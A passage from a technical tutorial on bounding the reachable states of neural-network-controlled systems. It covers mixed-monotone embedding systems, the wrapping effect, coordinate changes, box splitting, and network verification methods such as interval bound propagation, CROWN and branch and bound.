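with both variables between −5 and 5. The effect of x₂ on x₁' is 2x₂, which lies between −10 and 10, and the second option gives

d₁ = x̂₂² + 2 + 10(x₂ − x̂₂)

For a box in which x₂ runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the lower corner then moves at 2.25 − 10 = −7.75 and the upper corner at 12.25, while the true rate is always between 2 and 2.25. If one can show that x₂ stays within 0.5 of zero, the limits on the derivative shrink to −1 and 1 and the two rates become 1.25 and 3.25. This range is much narrower, but still much wider than the true one. An entry that never changes sign needs no added term, because either l or u is zero.

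### Every Lipschitz system has a decomposition function

Yang and colleagues showed that the recipe covers every differentiable function with bounded partial derivatives, and concluded that mixed monotonicity is a very common property. *Tight decomposition functions for mixed monotonicity*, by Yang and Ozay, later showed that practically every function has this property in discrete time. A function qualifies if it has a finite lowest and highest value on every box.

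When a is below b, Yang and Ozay's decomposition function D_i(a, b) is the lowest value of F_i on the box from a to b, and D_i(b, a) is the highest. Raising a shrinks the box, so the minimum cannot be lower. Raising b enlarges the box, so the minimum cannot be higher. A similar argument works for the maximum. When a = b, the box is a single point, so D_i(a, a) = F_i(a). For pairs in which neither copy is below the other, Yang and Ozay minimise over some variables and maximise over others, one at a time, and the result can depend on the order. The embedding system never reaches such pairs, so this ambiguity is harmless.

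Abate and colleagues adapted the formula to continuous time and added disturbances. For a ≤ b,

d_i(a, w_min, b, w_max) = the minimum of f_i(y, w) over all y between a and b **with y_i = a_i**, and all w between w_min and w_max

d_i(b, w_max, a, w_min) = the maximum of f_i(y, w) over all y between a and b **with y_i = b_i**, and all w between w_min and w_max

The condition on y_i restricts the search to one face of the box. A run must touch the lower face in direction i before it can leave through it, so the lower corner's motion in that direction only has to account for states on that face. For a system with one variable and no disturbance, each face is a single point, and the two corners follow the original equation.

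In continuous time, the embedding system is a differential equation, so the proof must also show that d is Lipschitz. If a corner of the box moves by some distance, every point of the old face has a point of the new face within that distance. The values of f_i at these two points differ by at most the Lipschitz constant times that distance, so the minimum changes by no more than that. The monotonicity conditions follow from shrinking and enlarging the face, as before. Raising a_i slides the face instead of shrinking it, but the definition exempts this case.

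No other decomposition function gives a smaller box. Let e be any other one, and take a state y on the lower face in direction i and a permitted w. Moving the first copy from a up to y leaves entry i unchanged, and moving the second copy from b down to y can only raise e_i. So

e_i(a, w_min, b, w_max) ≤ e_i(y, w, y, w) = f_i(y, w)

This holds for every y on the face and every permitted w, so e_i is at most the minimum. So the lower corner never moves up faster under e than under d, and by symmetry the upper corner never moves down faster. In *Mixed Monotone Reachability in Dynamical Systems*, Jafarpour (2025) applies the classical comparison theorem for two different systems to the two embedding systems to turn this comparison of rates into a comparison of boxes.

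Almost every system is therefore mixed-monotone, so we learn little about how well we can bracket an agent by proving that its closed loop has this property. Bracketing it in practice requires writing down a decomposition function that a computer can evaluate quickly. The min/max formula is often too slow because evaluating it requires finding the extremes of f over a box. In discrete time, as Yang and Ozay admit, this is the very problem that the decomposition function was supposed to solve. Abate and colleagues found explicit solutions for small examples, but these are piecewise, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

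The formula is easy to compute when every relevant derivative keeps one sign, since the extremes are then at known corners of the box. It is also easy for x₂² + 2, whose minimum is 2 if the range of x₂ includes zero and otherwise occurs at the end of the range nearer zero. *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions* (2023) constructs decomposition functions for polynomials from their Gram matrices, which represent a polynomial as a quadratic form. For a neural network, the usual substitute is an inclusion function, an easily computed outer estimate of the network's outputs over a box.

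Even the best decomposition function need not give the smallest box that contains the reachable set. The two-room example uses the best possible function, but its bounds are 14.18 to 15.82, while the exact range is 14.29 to 15.71. The bounds are too wide because they always depend partly on the corner where room 1 is coldest and room 2 is warmest, even when no real run is there. In discrete time, the min/max formula is exact for one step but generally not after that. The next section covers how quickly such errors build up.

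### Bounds from the inside

Abate and colleagues use the same machinery to obtain an inner bound, a set of states that the system can definitely reach, by running the system backward. The backward dynamics are x' = −f(x, w), and they have a decomposition function of their own, G. Start the corners at the initial box and let them follow

a' = −G(a, w_min, b, w_max)

b' = −G(b, w_max, a, w_min)

If a stays below b up to time T, the system can reach every state in the final box.

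To prove this, we follow any state y in the final box backward in time. The equations above are the backward embedding system with its direction reversed, so the box enclosing the backward run passes through the same boxes in reverse order and ends as the initial box. The backward run therefore ends at a permitted starting state, and running the system forward from there under the same disturbance leads to y.

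For the two rooms, again starting between 14 and 16 degrees, the inner box after one hour is 14.83 to 15.17 for room 1 and 14.64 to 15.36 for room 2. Every combination of temperatures in it is reachable. The outer box gave room 1 a range almost five times as wide, so the two boxes don't settle whether room 1 can reach an alarm temperature that lies inside the outer range but outside the inner one. After about 1.7 hours the lower and upper corners for room 1 cross, and from then on the method gives no inner bound.

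The method also gives no inner box when all the uncertainty comes from the disturbance. The proof works for any disturbance we choose when tracing the system backward, so for *every* permitted disturbance, each state in the inner box must be reachable from some suitable start. If the single room starts at exactly 15 degrees and an arbitrary agent replaces the disturbance, the corners cross at once, because no temperature is reachable from that one start under all heater settings.

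### Boxes that the system never leaves

Simulating the embedding system covers a finite time. A guarantee without a time limit can come from a box whose lower corner is not moving down in any entry and whose upper corner is not moving up in any entry. The original system can never leave such a box. From there, the embedding system's run climbs in the southeast order, which means that each box lies inside the one before. Because the boxes are nested, they converge, and their limit is an equilibrium of the embedding system. Coogan states that, whatever the disturbance, every run of the original system that starts in the first box approaches the limiting box, and no run leaves the limiting box once inside.

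A bracket that settles into a fixed box is desirable for safety over an unlimited time, although it was a limitation in the last section. If the box shrinks to a point, the original system also settles at that point. In the embedding system for the two rooms, the distance from 15 degrees to each side of the box eventually falls like e^(−0.34t), which proves that both rooms approach 15 degrees from anywhere in the starting box.

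Mathematicians built embedding systems for proofs of this kind well before engineers used them for reachability. Jean-Luc Gouzé applied the idea to Lotka–Volterra equations, which model interacting species, in a 1988 report, and developed it with Karl-Peter Hadeler in 1994. Enciso, Smith and Sontag (2005), in *Non-monotone systems decomposable into monotone systems with negative feedback*, took the technique from Gouzé and from Cosner. They studied systems in which a monotone part has an output that falls as its state rises, and this output is fed back as its input. The heated rooms have this form, with the building as the monotone part and the network supplying that output.

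Smith (2007), in *Global Stability for Mixed Monotone Systems*, reported that the embedding leads immediately to many stability results that others had recently published, and gave a new result suggesting that such proofs may not need the embedding. In 2015, Coogan and Murat Arcak extended the method to discrete-time systems with disturbances to compute reachable sets quickly. Abate and colleagues see Smale's construction for competing species as a forerunner of the embedding. The thin set where the two corners of an embedding system coincide carries the original dynamics, chaotic or not, as the surface does in Smale's construction.

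Coogan's example of a permanent box has a disturbance w between −2 and 2:

x₁' = −x₁ − x₁³ − x₂ − w

x₂' = −x₂ − x₂³ + x₁ + w³

Here x₁ raises x₂ while x₂ lowers x₁, so no sign flips make the system monotone. Only x₂ and w in the first equation have a lowering effect on another variable's rate, and the decomposition function is

d₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ − x̂₂ − ŵ

d₂ = −x₂ − x₂³ + x₁ + w³

Changing the sign of x₁, x₂ and w together leaves the equations unchanged, which suggests a box centred on zero, with corners (−p, −q) and (p, q). At the upper corner, x̂₂ is −q and ŵ is −2, while w is 2. Setting both rates to zero gives

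p + p³ = q + 2

q + q³ = p + 8

The only positive solution is p ≈ 1.3714 and q ≈ 1.9505, which agrees with Coogan's ±(1.37, 1.95). It is unique because the first equation makes q an increasing function of p, and the second then determines p.

Every run approaches this box, wherever it starts. Any starting state lies in a square box from (−c, −c) to (c, c) for some c greater than 2. The upper corner's rates are 2 − c³ and 8 − c³, both negative, and by symmetry the lower corner's rates are both positive. The square therefore shrinks toward an equilibrium, and the only one it can reach is the one above.

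The box is nearly as tight as possible in x₁. If w stays at −2, the state settles at about (1.33, −1.71), so any box that attracts all runs must extend to at least 1.33 in x₁, and this one extends to 1.37. The bound on x₂ may be looser, because the upper corner combines a disturbance of −2 in the first equation with one of +2 in the second, while the real disturbance can take only one value at a time.

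The published corners are rounded, and a run can leave the resulting box, ±(1.37, 1.95). At x₁ = 1.37, x₂ = −1.95 and w = −2, the first equation gives x₁' ≈ +0.009, so a run can exit through that corner, though it cannot get far. A sound guarantee requires rounding outward. With ±(1.38, 1.96), the two rates at the upper corner are about −0.05 and −0.11, and no permitted disturbance can push the state out.

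## What makes a bracket tight enough to be useful?

Almost every closed loop has a decomposition function, so an engineer can nearly always build a bracket, but it may be too wide to prove anything. Abate and Coogan trace the excess width to four causes in *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020). The decomposition function may be looser than it needs to be. Even the tightest one may change quickly as its two copies of the state move apart. The starting states may fit badly into a box. The reachable set may also fit badly, as when it is a thin diagonal strip that fills very little of even the smallest box around it.

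### The cost of a good decomposition function

Simulating the embedding system with the tightest decomposition function can take a lot of computation, even though the system has only twice as many equations as the original. Evaluating that function requires solving an optimisation problem or using a formula that may have exponentially many pieces, and Coogan notes that a simulation must do this at every time step.

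The recipe based on derivative bounds avoids this problem, but its added terms widen the box. If the effect of x₂ on x₁' lies between −L and L, and x₂ is uncertain by one unit, the best decomposition function widens the box at a rate of at most L. The added term can contribute another 2L, so the recipe's box can widen three times as fast.

Khajenejad and Yong (2021) reduce this loss in *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability*. They try every combination of the recipe's two options for each variable and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. They prove that no decomposition function in a much larger, infinite family does better. The search is finite, but the number of combinations doubles with each variable whose influence can change sign. They also found that no single method always gave the narrowest bounds, so it helps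 to combine several. Abate and Coogan show how to combine two decomposition functions inside the embedding system. At every moment, the lower corner moves at the higher of the two rates the functions give, and the upper corner moves at the lower of the two. The resulting box always fits inside both of the boxes the functions would give separately.

The tightest possible bracket can be hard to compute even for a linear system. If we know the coefficients of x' = Ax only to within intervals, the matrix that maps starting states to later ones is also uncertain. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) proves that finding the sharpest limits on that matrix's entries is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing it would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones.

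### The wrapping effect

A box can be far too wide even if the decomposition function is the best possible. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁

The state circles around zero and completes a turn every 2π units of time. A square of starting states turns with it like a rigid tile, so its size never changes. The best decomposition function is d₁ = x₂, d₂ = −x̂₁, and the corners of the box follow

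a₁' = a₂, a₂' = −b₁

b₁' = b₂, b₂' = −a₁

Subtracting the lower corner from the upper one gives the widths w₁ and w₂ of the box:

w₁' = w₂, w₂' = w₁

If the box starts as a square, both widths grow in proportion to e^t. After one full turn, every state is back where it began, but the box has grown to e^(2π), or about 535, times its original width.

After a short time the true set is a slightly tilted square, so an upright box around it has an empty triangle in each corner. The embedding system doesn't record which parts of the box are empty, so it carries the triangles forward as if the weight could be there, and then needs a larger box to enclose them. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*.

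*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), which uses the same rotation as a test case and credits it to Ramon Moore, gives the growth for separate steps. Turning a square by an angle θ and enclosing it in a new upright box multiplies its width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. In a full turn of eight 45-degree steps, each step multiplies the width by √2, for a total factor of 16. With sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees the total is 72, and it approaches 535 as the steps become shorter. Shorter steps make the bound worse because every new box adds empty corners, whereas in an ordinary simulation they usually improve accuracy.

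Friction helps the weight much sooner than it helps the box. Suppose each state also decays at rate c:

x₁' = −c·x₁ + x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − c·x₂

The true square now shrinks like e^(−ct) for every positive c, but the width of the box changes like e^((1−c)t), so the box shrinks only if c is greater than 1. With c = 0.5, the true square shrinks to 4 per cent of its original width in one turn while the box becomes 23 times as wide, so someone who saw only the box could not distinguish this system from an unstable one.

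### What determines the width of the box

The same subtraction works for any linear system x' = Ax + Bw. The widths obey

w' = M·w + |B|·v

where v lists the widths of the disturbance's ranges and |B| is B with every entry replaced by its absolute value. M is the *comparison matrix*. It has the same diagonal as A, but its off-diagonal entries are the absolute values of those in A. The box stays bounded for all time if M is stable, meaning that every solution of w' = Mw dies away. Stability of A itself is not enough.

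For the two heated rooms of the last section, taking absolute values changes the −0.7 to 0.7, so the box shrinks in the long run like e^(−0.34t), while the true differences between runs shrink like e^(−0.8t). If flipping the signs of some variables makes a system monotone, the same flips turn A into M, and the box grows or shrinks at the system's own rate. So for linear systems, only feedback loops with an odd number of minus signs cause wrapping.

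The controller that holds a robot arm in position contains such a loop. It typically pushes back in proportion to the arm's position and velocity:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −p·x₁ − k·x₂

The comparison matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (p, −k), is unstable for every positive p, however large the damping k. A box bounding the arm's position and velocity therefore grows without limit, even though the arm itself settles.

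In discrete time the diagonal entries also lose their signs, so the effect can be stronger. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives the example of a digital filter that computes each output from the previous two:

x_n = 1.8·x_{n−1} − 0.9·x_{n−2} + 0.047·(u_n + u_{n−1} + u_{n−2})

With inputs u between 9.95 and 10.05, the output settles near 14. In the long run, each step multiplies the differences between runs by 0.9487 but multiplies the interval widths by 2.208. The computed interval is 117 wide after ten steps and about 10³³ after a hundred.

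In a nonlinear system, the entries of the Jacobian vary from state to state. One can build a matrix from the largest value of each diagonal entry and the largest absolute value of each off-diagonal entry over the region of interest. This matrix bounds how fast the widths can grow under the tightest decomposition function. *PIRK* (2020), a software tool for systems with very many variables, includes both the mixed-monotone method and a *growth bound* method, which uses a matrix of this kind to compute the size of the box directly.

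### Contraction of the embedding system

A system is *contracting* if the distance between any two of its runs shrinks at some exponential rate. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove that the contraction rate of the embedding system limits the growth of the box. Let r(t) be the largest difference, in any variable, between a corner of the box and the true state. Then

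r(t) ≤ e^(λt)·r(0) + (e^(λt) − 1)/λ · (ℓ_u·ε + ℓ_w·δ)

Here ε is the error in the bounds on the network's outputs, δ is the largest distance between the disturbance and its limits, and ℓ_u and ℓ_w measure how strongly actions and disturbances affect the embedding system. The rate λ comes from the Jacobian J of the embedding system. It is the largest value, over all rows and all relevant states, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries in the row. The proof derives an inequality for r' and applies a one-dimensional comparison argument, like the one behind the comparison lemma.

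For the damped spring, λ is 1 − c, which matches the growth found above. If λ is negative, the effect of the starting uncertainty decays, and the other two errors stay bounded. The formula is quick to evaluate but can overestimate λ. For the two rooms it gives λ = −0.1, although the box eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.34.

The Jacobian of a loop that contains a large network is hard to bound directly, so Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler limit on λ, which is the rate of the environment alone plus ℓ_u times the Lipschitz constant of the network's bounds. For the rooms this limit is −0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.5, which is positive, so we can no longer conclude from it that the box shrinks. The limit is looser because it counts the wall and the heater separately, although their effects partly cancel. By this measure, a network with a small Lipschitz constant is easier to bracket, whatever its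 task.

### Changing the coordinates

The position and velocity of the robot arm are a poor choice of axes for a box. Take p = 1 and k = 3, for which the box grows like e^(0.30t). If we measure the state by

y₁ = 2.618·x₁ + x₂, y₂ = 0.382·x₁ + x₂

the equations separate into y₁' = −0.382·y₁ and y₂' = −2.618·y₂. The system is now monotone, and both widths shrink. In the original coordinates, the box in y is a slanted parallelogram.

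Abate and Coogan apply this idea to nonlinear systems. One of their examples is

x₁' = x₁ − x₂ + x₂³ + w, x₂' = x₁ − x₂

With y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂, the system becomes y₁' = y₂³ + w, y₂' = y₁, which is monotone. The embedding system then gives the smallest parallelogram around the reachable set with sides along lines of constant y₁ and y₂. If no such change of variables is available, each parallelogram the method produces still contains the reachable set, so one can compute several and keep their overlap. In another two-variable example, Abate and Coogan intersected ten parallelograms and obtained a region with an area of 1.71, about two and a half times the true reachable set's area of 0.67.

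When c is below 1, the bound on the damped spring grows in every fixed pair of coordinates, even though the spring's motion decays. In any such coordinates, the matrix of this spiral has off-diagonal entries of opposite sign whose product is −1 or lower. Replacing those entries with their absolute values gives a comparison system with a growth rate of at least 1 − c, which is positive.

However, the axes can move. Rudolf Lohner's method chooses new perpendicular axes at every step, so the box turns with the states. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) cites experiments in which this was one of the most efficient ways to reduce wrapping. But when Revol tested the method on stable systems with 10 and 100 variables, the widths still diverged after a few dozen steps. Revol recommends rescaling the system first and then running Lohner's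 method alongside the plain one.

Two other methods did better in Revol's tests with ten variables. Computing only every k-th state, with k large enough for the widths to shrink, made the bounds converge and took less than 0.005 seconds. It works for the same reason that boxing the spring every quarter turn causes no growth. But it requires the same matrix at every step, and Revol calls it ad hoc. *Affine arithmetic*, which tracks the errors that different quantities share so that they can cancel, is much more general. It also converged, but took more than eight seconds. With a hundred variables it took over a minute, and its bounds eventually diverged too.

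### Redundant variables

A box in two variables has four faces. Tracking x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as well adds four more, which cut off the corners and leave an octagon. Each face must move outward as fast as any state on it does. For the frictionless spring and a regular polygon with n faces, that speed is tan(π/n) times the distance from the centre to the face. For a square the factor is 1, so the square grows as e^t. For an octagon it is 0.41, so the octagon grows 13.5-fold in one turn, compared with 535-fold for the square. A polygon with sixteen faces grows 3.5-fold.

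The extra variables add no information about the system, since x₁ and x₂ determine them. They help because the box doesn't capture how x₁ and x₂ are related, and the extra limits preserve part of that relation. Khajenejad and Yong use redundant variables in this way, together with physical constraints and sensor readings. After each step, their algorithm shrinks the box by removing states that violate the constraints. For two rooms that share one heater, a limit on the total heat would rule out the corner of the box in which both rooms are at their warmest.

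### Splitting the box

One can divide the box into smaller boxes instead of changing its shape, then run the embedding system from each and take the union of the results. For nonlinear systems, a smaller box narrows the range of each derivative, which makes the decomposition function tighter. Khajenejad and Yong prove that the error in their bounds on f shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box.

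Splitting doesn't slow the wrapping, though. For the frictionless spring, each small square still grows 535-fold in one turn. To keep the union within twice the true width, we would have to cut each side into 535 parts, which makes about 286,000 squares. A second turn would need 535 times as many parts per side. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of variables, since halving every side of a box in n dimensions produces 2^n of them.

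Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce this computation by cutting only where and when a box is growing too fast. Their algorithm simulates each box for a fraction of the time until the controller's next action and extrapolates its width. If the extrapolated width exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm goes back and cuts the box into 2^n parts. It can reuse the larger box's bounds on the network's outputs for the new boxes, which saves time because those bounds usually take the longest to compute.

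One test of adaptive splitting used a four-variable model of a vehicle controlled by a network with two layers of 100 neurons. Uniform splitting took 4.27 seconds and enclosed the final states in a box of volume 0.803. Adaptive splitting took 3.33 seconds and gave a volume of 0.787. When the algorithm recomputed the network bounds less often, it took only 1.58 seconds, but the volume rose to 1.689. In this example, much of the excess width therefore came from the network bounds rather than the vehicle's motion. Splitting the starting set changes the disturbance term in the formula for r(t) only if it improves the rates.

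### Sets that turn with the system

A disc would have enclosed the spring's states without growing, because rotation maps a disc to itself. With damping, the disc shrinks for every positive c. The smallest disc around the starting square is √2 times as wide as the square, so a final box drawn around the disc is at most √2 times as wide as the starting square, however long the spring has been running. The embedding box loosens by a similar factor repeatedly.

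The right shape depends on the system. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) compares three ways of measuring distance in a system with six variables. Under the ordinary measure, distances shrink to at most 0.850 of their value at each step. Stretching the axes lowers this factor to 0.808, and also allowing tilted ellipsoids lowers it to 0.721. The tilted-ellipsoid measure increases the disturbance's measured radius from 0.245 to 0.346, but the resulting error bound is still about a quarter smaller than under the ordinary measure.

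The shape can also change along the way. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, describe a set by its faces, each of the form α·(x − z) ≤ y. Here z is the state of one simulated run at the centre, α is the direction that the face points in, and y is its distance from the centre, measured in units that depend on α. For a linear system x' = Ax, they let the directions turn according to

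α' = −Aᵀα

where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. Then α·(x − z) stays constant along every run, so y doesn't have to grow at all. For the spring, this rule turns the square with the states and eliminates the wrapping completely.

For a nonlinear system, Harapanahalli and Coogan replace A with the Jacobian at the central run. The faces then need to move outward only to cover disturbances and the linearization error. For smooth systems, halving the size of the set reduces this error to about a quarter. They tested the method on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a system with an attracting cycle. The computation covered slightly more than one cycle and took 0.00763 seconds after compilation. The reachable set passed entirely through the initial set, which verified that the cycle is stable.

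Their set still comes from a single run of a larger system. That system is monotone when y grows as slowly as permitted, meaning that if two descriptions have the same centre and directions, the one that starts with larger values of y keeps them larger. The bracket therefore still relies on comparison, although its faces are no longer upper and lower limits on individual variables.

More elaborate shapes take longer to compute. For a robot arm with four state variables, Harapanahalli and Coogan used ellipsoids and solved an optimisation problem at each of 1,000 time steps, which took 18.6 seconds in total. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats the change of shape as a control problem and searches for the sequence of shapes that gives the most accurate final bound. *Geometric Reachability for Attitude Control Systems via Contraction Theory* (2025)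 bounds the orientation and spin of a rotating body by placing balls around a finite number of simulations, and finds the best measure of distance separately for each time interval.

All of these methods need one central run that represents the others. If the starting set is so large that the Jacobian varies greatly across it, turning the faces with the central run may not help much, and the set has to be split first.

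### What each assumption buys

An engineer can check the following properties of a closed loop to estimate how tight its bracket will be. Several can hold at once.

| Assumption about the closed loop | What it buys |
|---|---|
| The dynamics are locally Lipschitz. | A decomposition function exists, and the box is sound. Its width may be useless. |
| The off-diagonal derivatives have known limits. | A decomposition function that is cheap to evaluate, but may widen the box several times faster than the best one. |
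| Each off-diagonal derivative keeps one sign. | The best decomposition function, at almost no cost. The box can still wrap. |
| The system is monotone, perhaps after a change of coordinates. | The smallest possible box in those coordinates, with no wrapping. |
| A comparison matrix that is valid throughout the region is stable. | Widths that stay bounded for all time, even with disturbances. |
| The system contracts in some measure of distance. | Balls or ellipsoids that stay bounded, even where a box would grow. |
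| The dynamics are smooth and the starting set is small. | Faces that turn with the system, leaving only disturbances and second-order errors to cover. |
| The network's bounds have a small Lipschitz constant. | A limit on how much the agent can add to the growth of the box. |
| Some variables obey known constraints. | A way to cut impossible states out of the box after each step. |

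## How are the outputs of a neural network enclosed?

To get a tighter bracket, we need bounds on the agent's outputs. We could read these off the formula for the small network in the heated room, but we need a program to find them for a network with thousands of *neurons*, each of which computes one entry of a layer's output.

### Inclusion functions

An *inclusion function* for a function g takes a box of inputs and returns a box that contains g(z) for every z in the input box. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) defines three properties an inclusion function can have. An inclusion function is *monotone* if, whenever one input box lies inside another, the output box of the first lies inside the output box of the second. It is *thin* if it returns exactly g(x) when the input box is the single point x.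 It is *minimal* if it always returns the smallest box that contains the outputs.

A thin and monotone inclusion function is a decomposition function in another notation. The minimal inclusion function corresponds to Yang and Ozay's min/max formula and is just as hard to compute.

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the minimal output box is never wider than the Lipschitz constant of g times the width of the input box. The room's network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so over any two-degree range of temperatures its minimal bounds are at most 2 apart. The theorem doesn't cover non-minimal inclusion functions, which can give wider boxes than the Lipschitz bound.

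The usual way to build an inclusion function is to take a formula for g and replace each operation with one that acts on intervals. The result depends on how g is written. Jafarpour and colleagues give the example of (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the procedure gives 0 to 4 for its square, which is the exact range. If we expand the square to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², the same procedure gives −2 to 4, because it lets each term take its extreme value independently of the others. If we divide the input square into 1,024 smaller squares, apply the expanded formula to each, and take the union of the results, the lower end rises from −2 to about −0.24.

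### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* applies this substitution to a network one layer at a time. A layer computes z = Wx + c and applies the ReLU to each entry of z. If each entry xᵢ is within rᵢ of a centre mᵢ, then each entry of z is within the matching entry of |W|r of the matching entry of Wm + c, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Because the ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of each interval gives the range of that neuron's output. These ranges form the input box for the next layer. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives a rule of this kind for every operation in a ReLU network and proves that the combination is sound. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

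Take the network

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

with x between 0 and 1. The first neuron's output is between 1 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals gives a range from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0 = 2. The true output is always (x + 1) − x = 1. The upper bound of 2 combines x = 1 in the first neuron with x = 0 in the second.

The room's network, max(0, 17.5 − x) − max(0, 12.5 − x), has the same weakness. Between 10 and 12 degrees it heats at exactly 5, but the intervals for its two neurons are 5.5 to 7.5 and 0.5 to 2.5, so the interval for their difference is 3 to 7. This interval is 4 wide, twice the Lipschitz bound.

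### Linear bound propagation

The errors above arise because an interval contains no information about how a neuron's output depends on x. *Linear bound propagation* keeps that information by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers. A widely used version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and h. If l is at least zero, the ReLU leaves z unchanged, so the upper and lower bounding lines are both z. If h is at most zero, both lines are zero. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*, meaning that it is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. Its output is then at most h(z − l)/(h − l), the chord joining the ends of the ReLU's graph between l and h, and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1.

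The method then works backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer's neurons, and the method replaces those in the same way until only the network's input remains. A linear function over a box is highest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. For a lower bound, the method swaps the upper and lower lines and finds the lowest corner instead. The limits l and h for each hidden neuron come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers first, which makes the method slower than interval propagation.

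For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on the range 0 to 1, both neurons are always active, so the backward pass replaces them with x + 1 and x. The x cancels, and the lower and upper bounds are both exactly 1.

When a neuron is unstable, the bounds depend on the slope α of its lower line. Between 11 and 14 degrees, the first neuron in the room's network is always active and the second is unstable. With z = 12.5 − x, which ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, the heating is z + 5 − ReLU(z). Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line αz gives an upper bound of 5 + (1 − α)z. This bound reaches 6.5 when α = 0 but equals the true maximum of 5 when α = 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

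The following table compares the two methods on the room's network, with the best α for each linear bound.

| Room temperature | True heating | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 10 to 12 | 5 | 3 to 7 | 5 |
| 11 to 14 | 3.5 to 5 | 2 to 6.5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| 10 to 20 | 0 to 5 | −2.5 to 7.5 | −0.625 to 5.625 |

In the last row both neurons are unstable, and no choice of α makes the linear bounds exact. At 12.5 degrees, the first neuron outputs 5 and the second outputs zero, but the chord for the first neuron allows an output of 5.625. Any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex shape must allow 5.625 together with zero.

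Unlike the bounds from interval propagation, linear bounds are not always monotone, so shrinking the input range can loosen them. A common rule sets α to 1 if h is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. For temperatures from 10.9 to 14, this rule gives an upper bound of 5, but for the smaller range from 11.1 to 14 it gives 6.4. Both bounds are sound, and so is an embedding system that uses such bounds, because the comparison theorem requires only one of its two systems to preserve order, and the embedding system built from the minimal inclusion function does.

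### Exact answers by branch and bound

We can remove the error in the table's last row by treating two cases separately. If the room is below 12.5 degrees, both neurons are active and the heating is exactly 5. If it is above 12.5 degrees, the second neuron is off, and the linear bounds on the first give a range of 0 to 5. Together, the two cases give the exact range, 0 to 5.

*Branch and bound* does this systematically. A verifier usually starts from a yes-or-no question, such as whether the heating can ever exceed 5.2. It computes bounds and stops if they answer the question. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, or it cuts the input box in two. It then computes new bounds for each part and discards every part where they prove the property. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample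 by following the network's gradient towards a violation. For a ReLU network, the process can always finish, because once every neuron's case is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program finds its exact extremes. Repeating the question with different thresholds can turn the answers into a range.

With n unstable neurons there can be 2^n cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds eliminate most of them early. Much recent work tries to eliminate more. Davis (2026) added a lookahead step to two verifiers, so that they try out possible splits before choosing one, and found consistent speedups. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, use linear constraints to cut away parts of a box that need no further checking. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this reduced both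 the problem size and the running time by more than half in tests on neural Lyapunov functions.

No one knows a method that avoids exponential growth in every case, and there may be none. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as a standard problem called 3-SAT. That problem asks whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A ReLU network can encode any such list. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" fails only if A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, and

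ReLU(B − A − C)

is 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives zero exactly when every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable rule out fractions, since ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A program that could quickly decide whether any input makes both sums zero could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

This hardness concerns the worst case. The competition includes a benchmark built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN answered all 100 instances correctly.

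### What intervals can never prove

Since exact verification is hard, it would help to have networks for which the cheap bounds are already good enough. Mirman and colleagues found a limit on this for intervals, using only three points on a line. The network should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. One network that does this is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which equals 1 − |x|. It is positive on the whole interval from −r to r for every r below 1. In interval propagation, each neuron ranges from 0 to r independently, so the lower bound is 1 − 2r, and the method can prove that f is positive only for r below 0.5.

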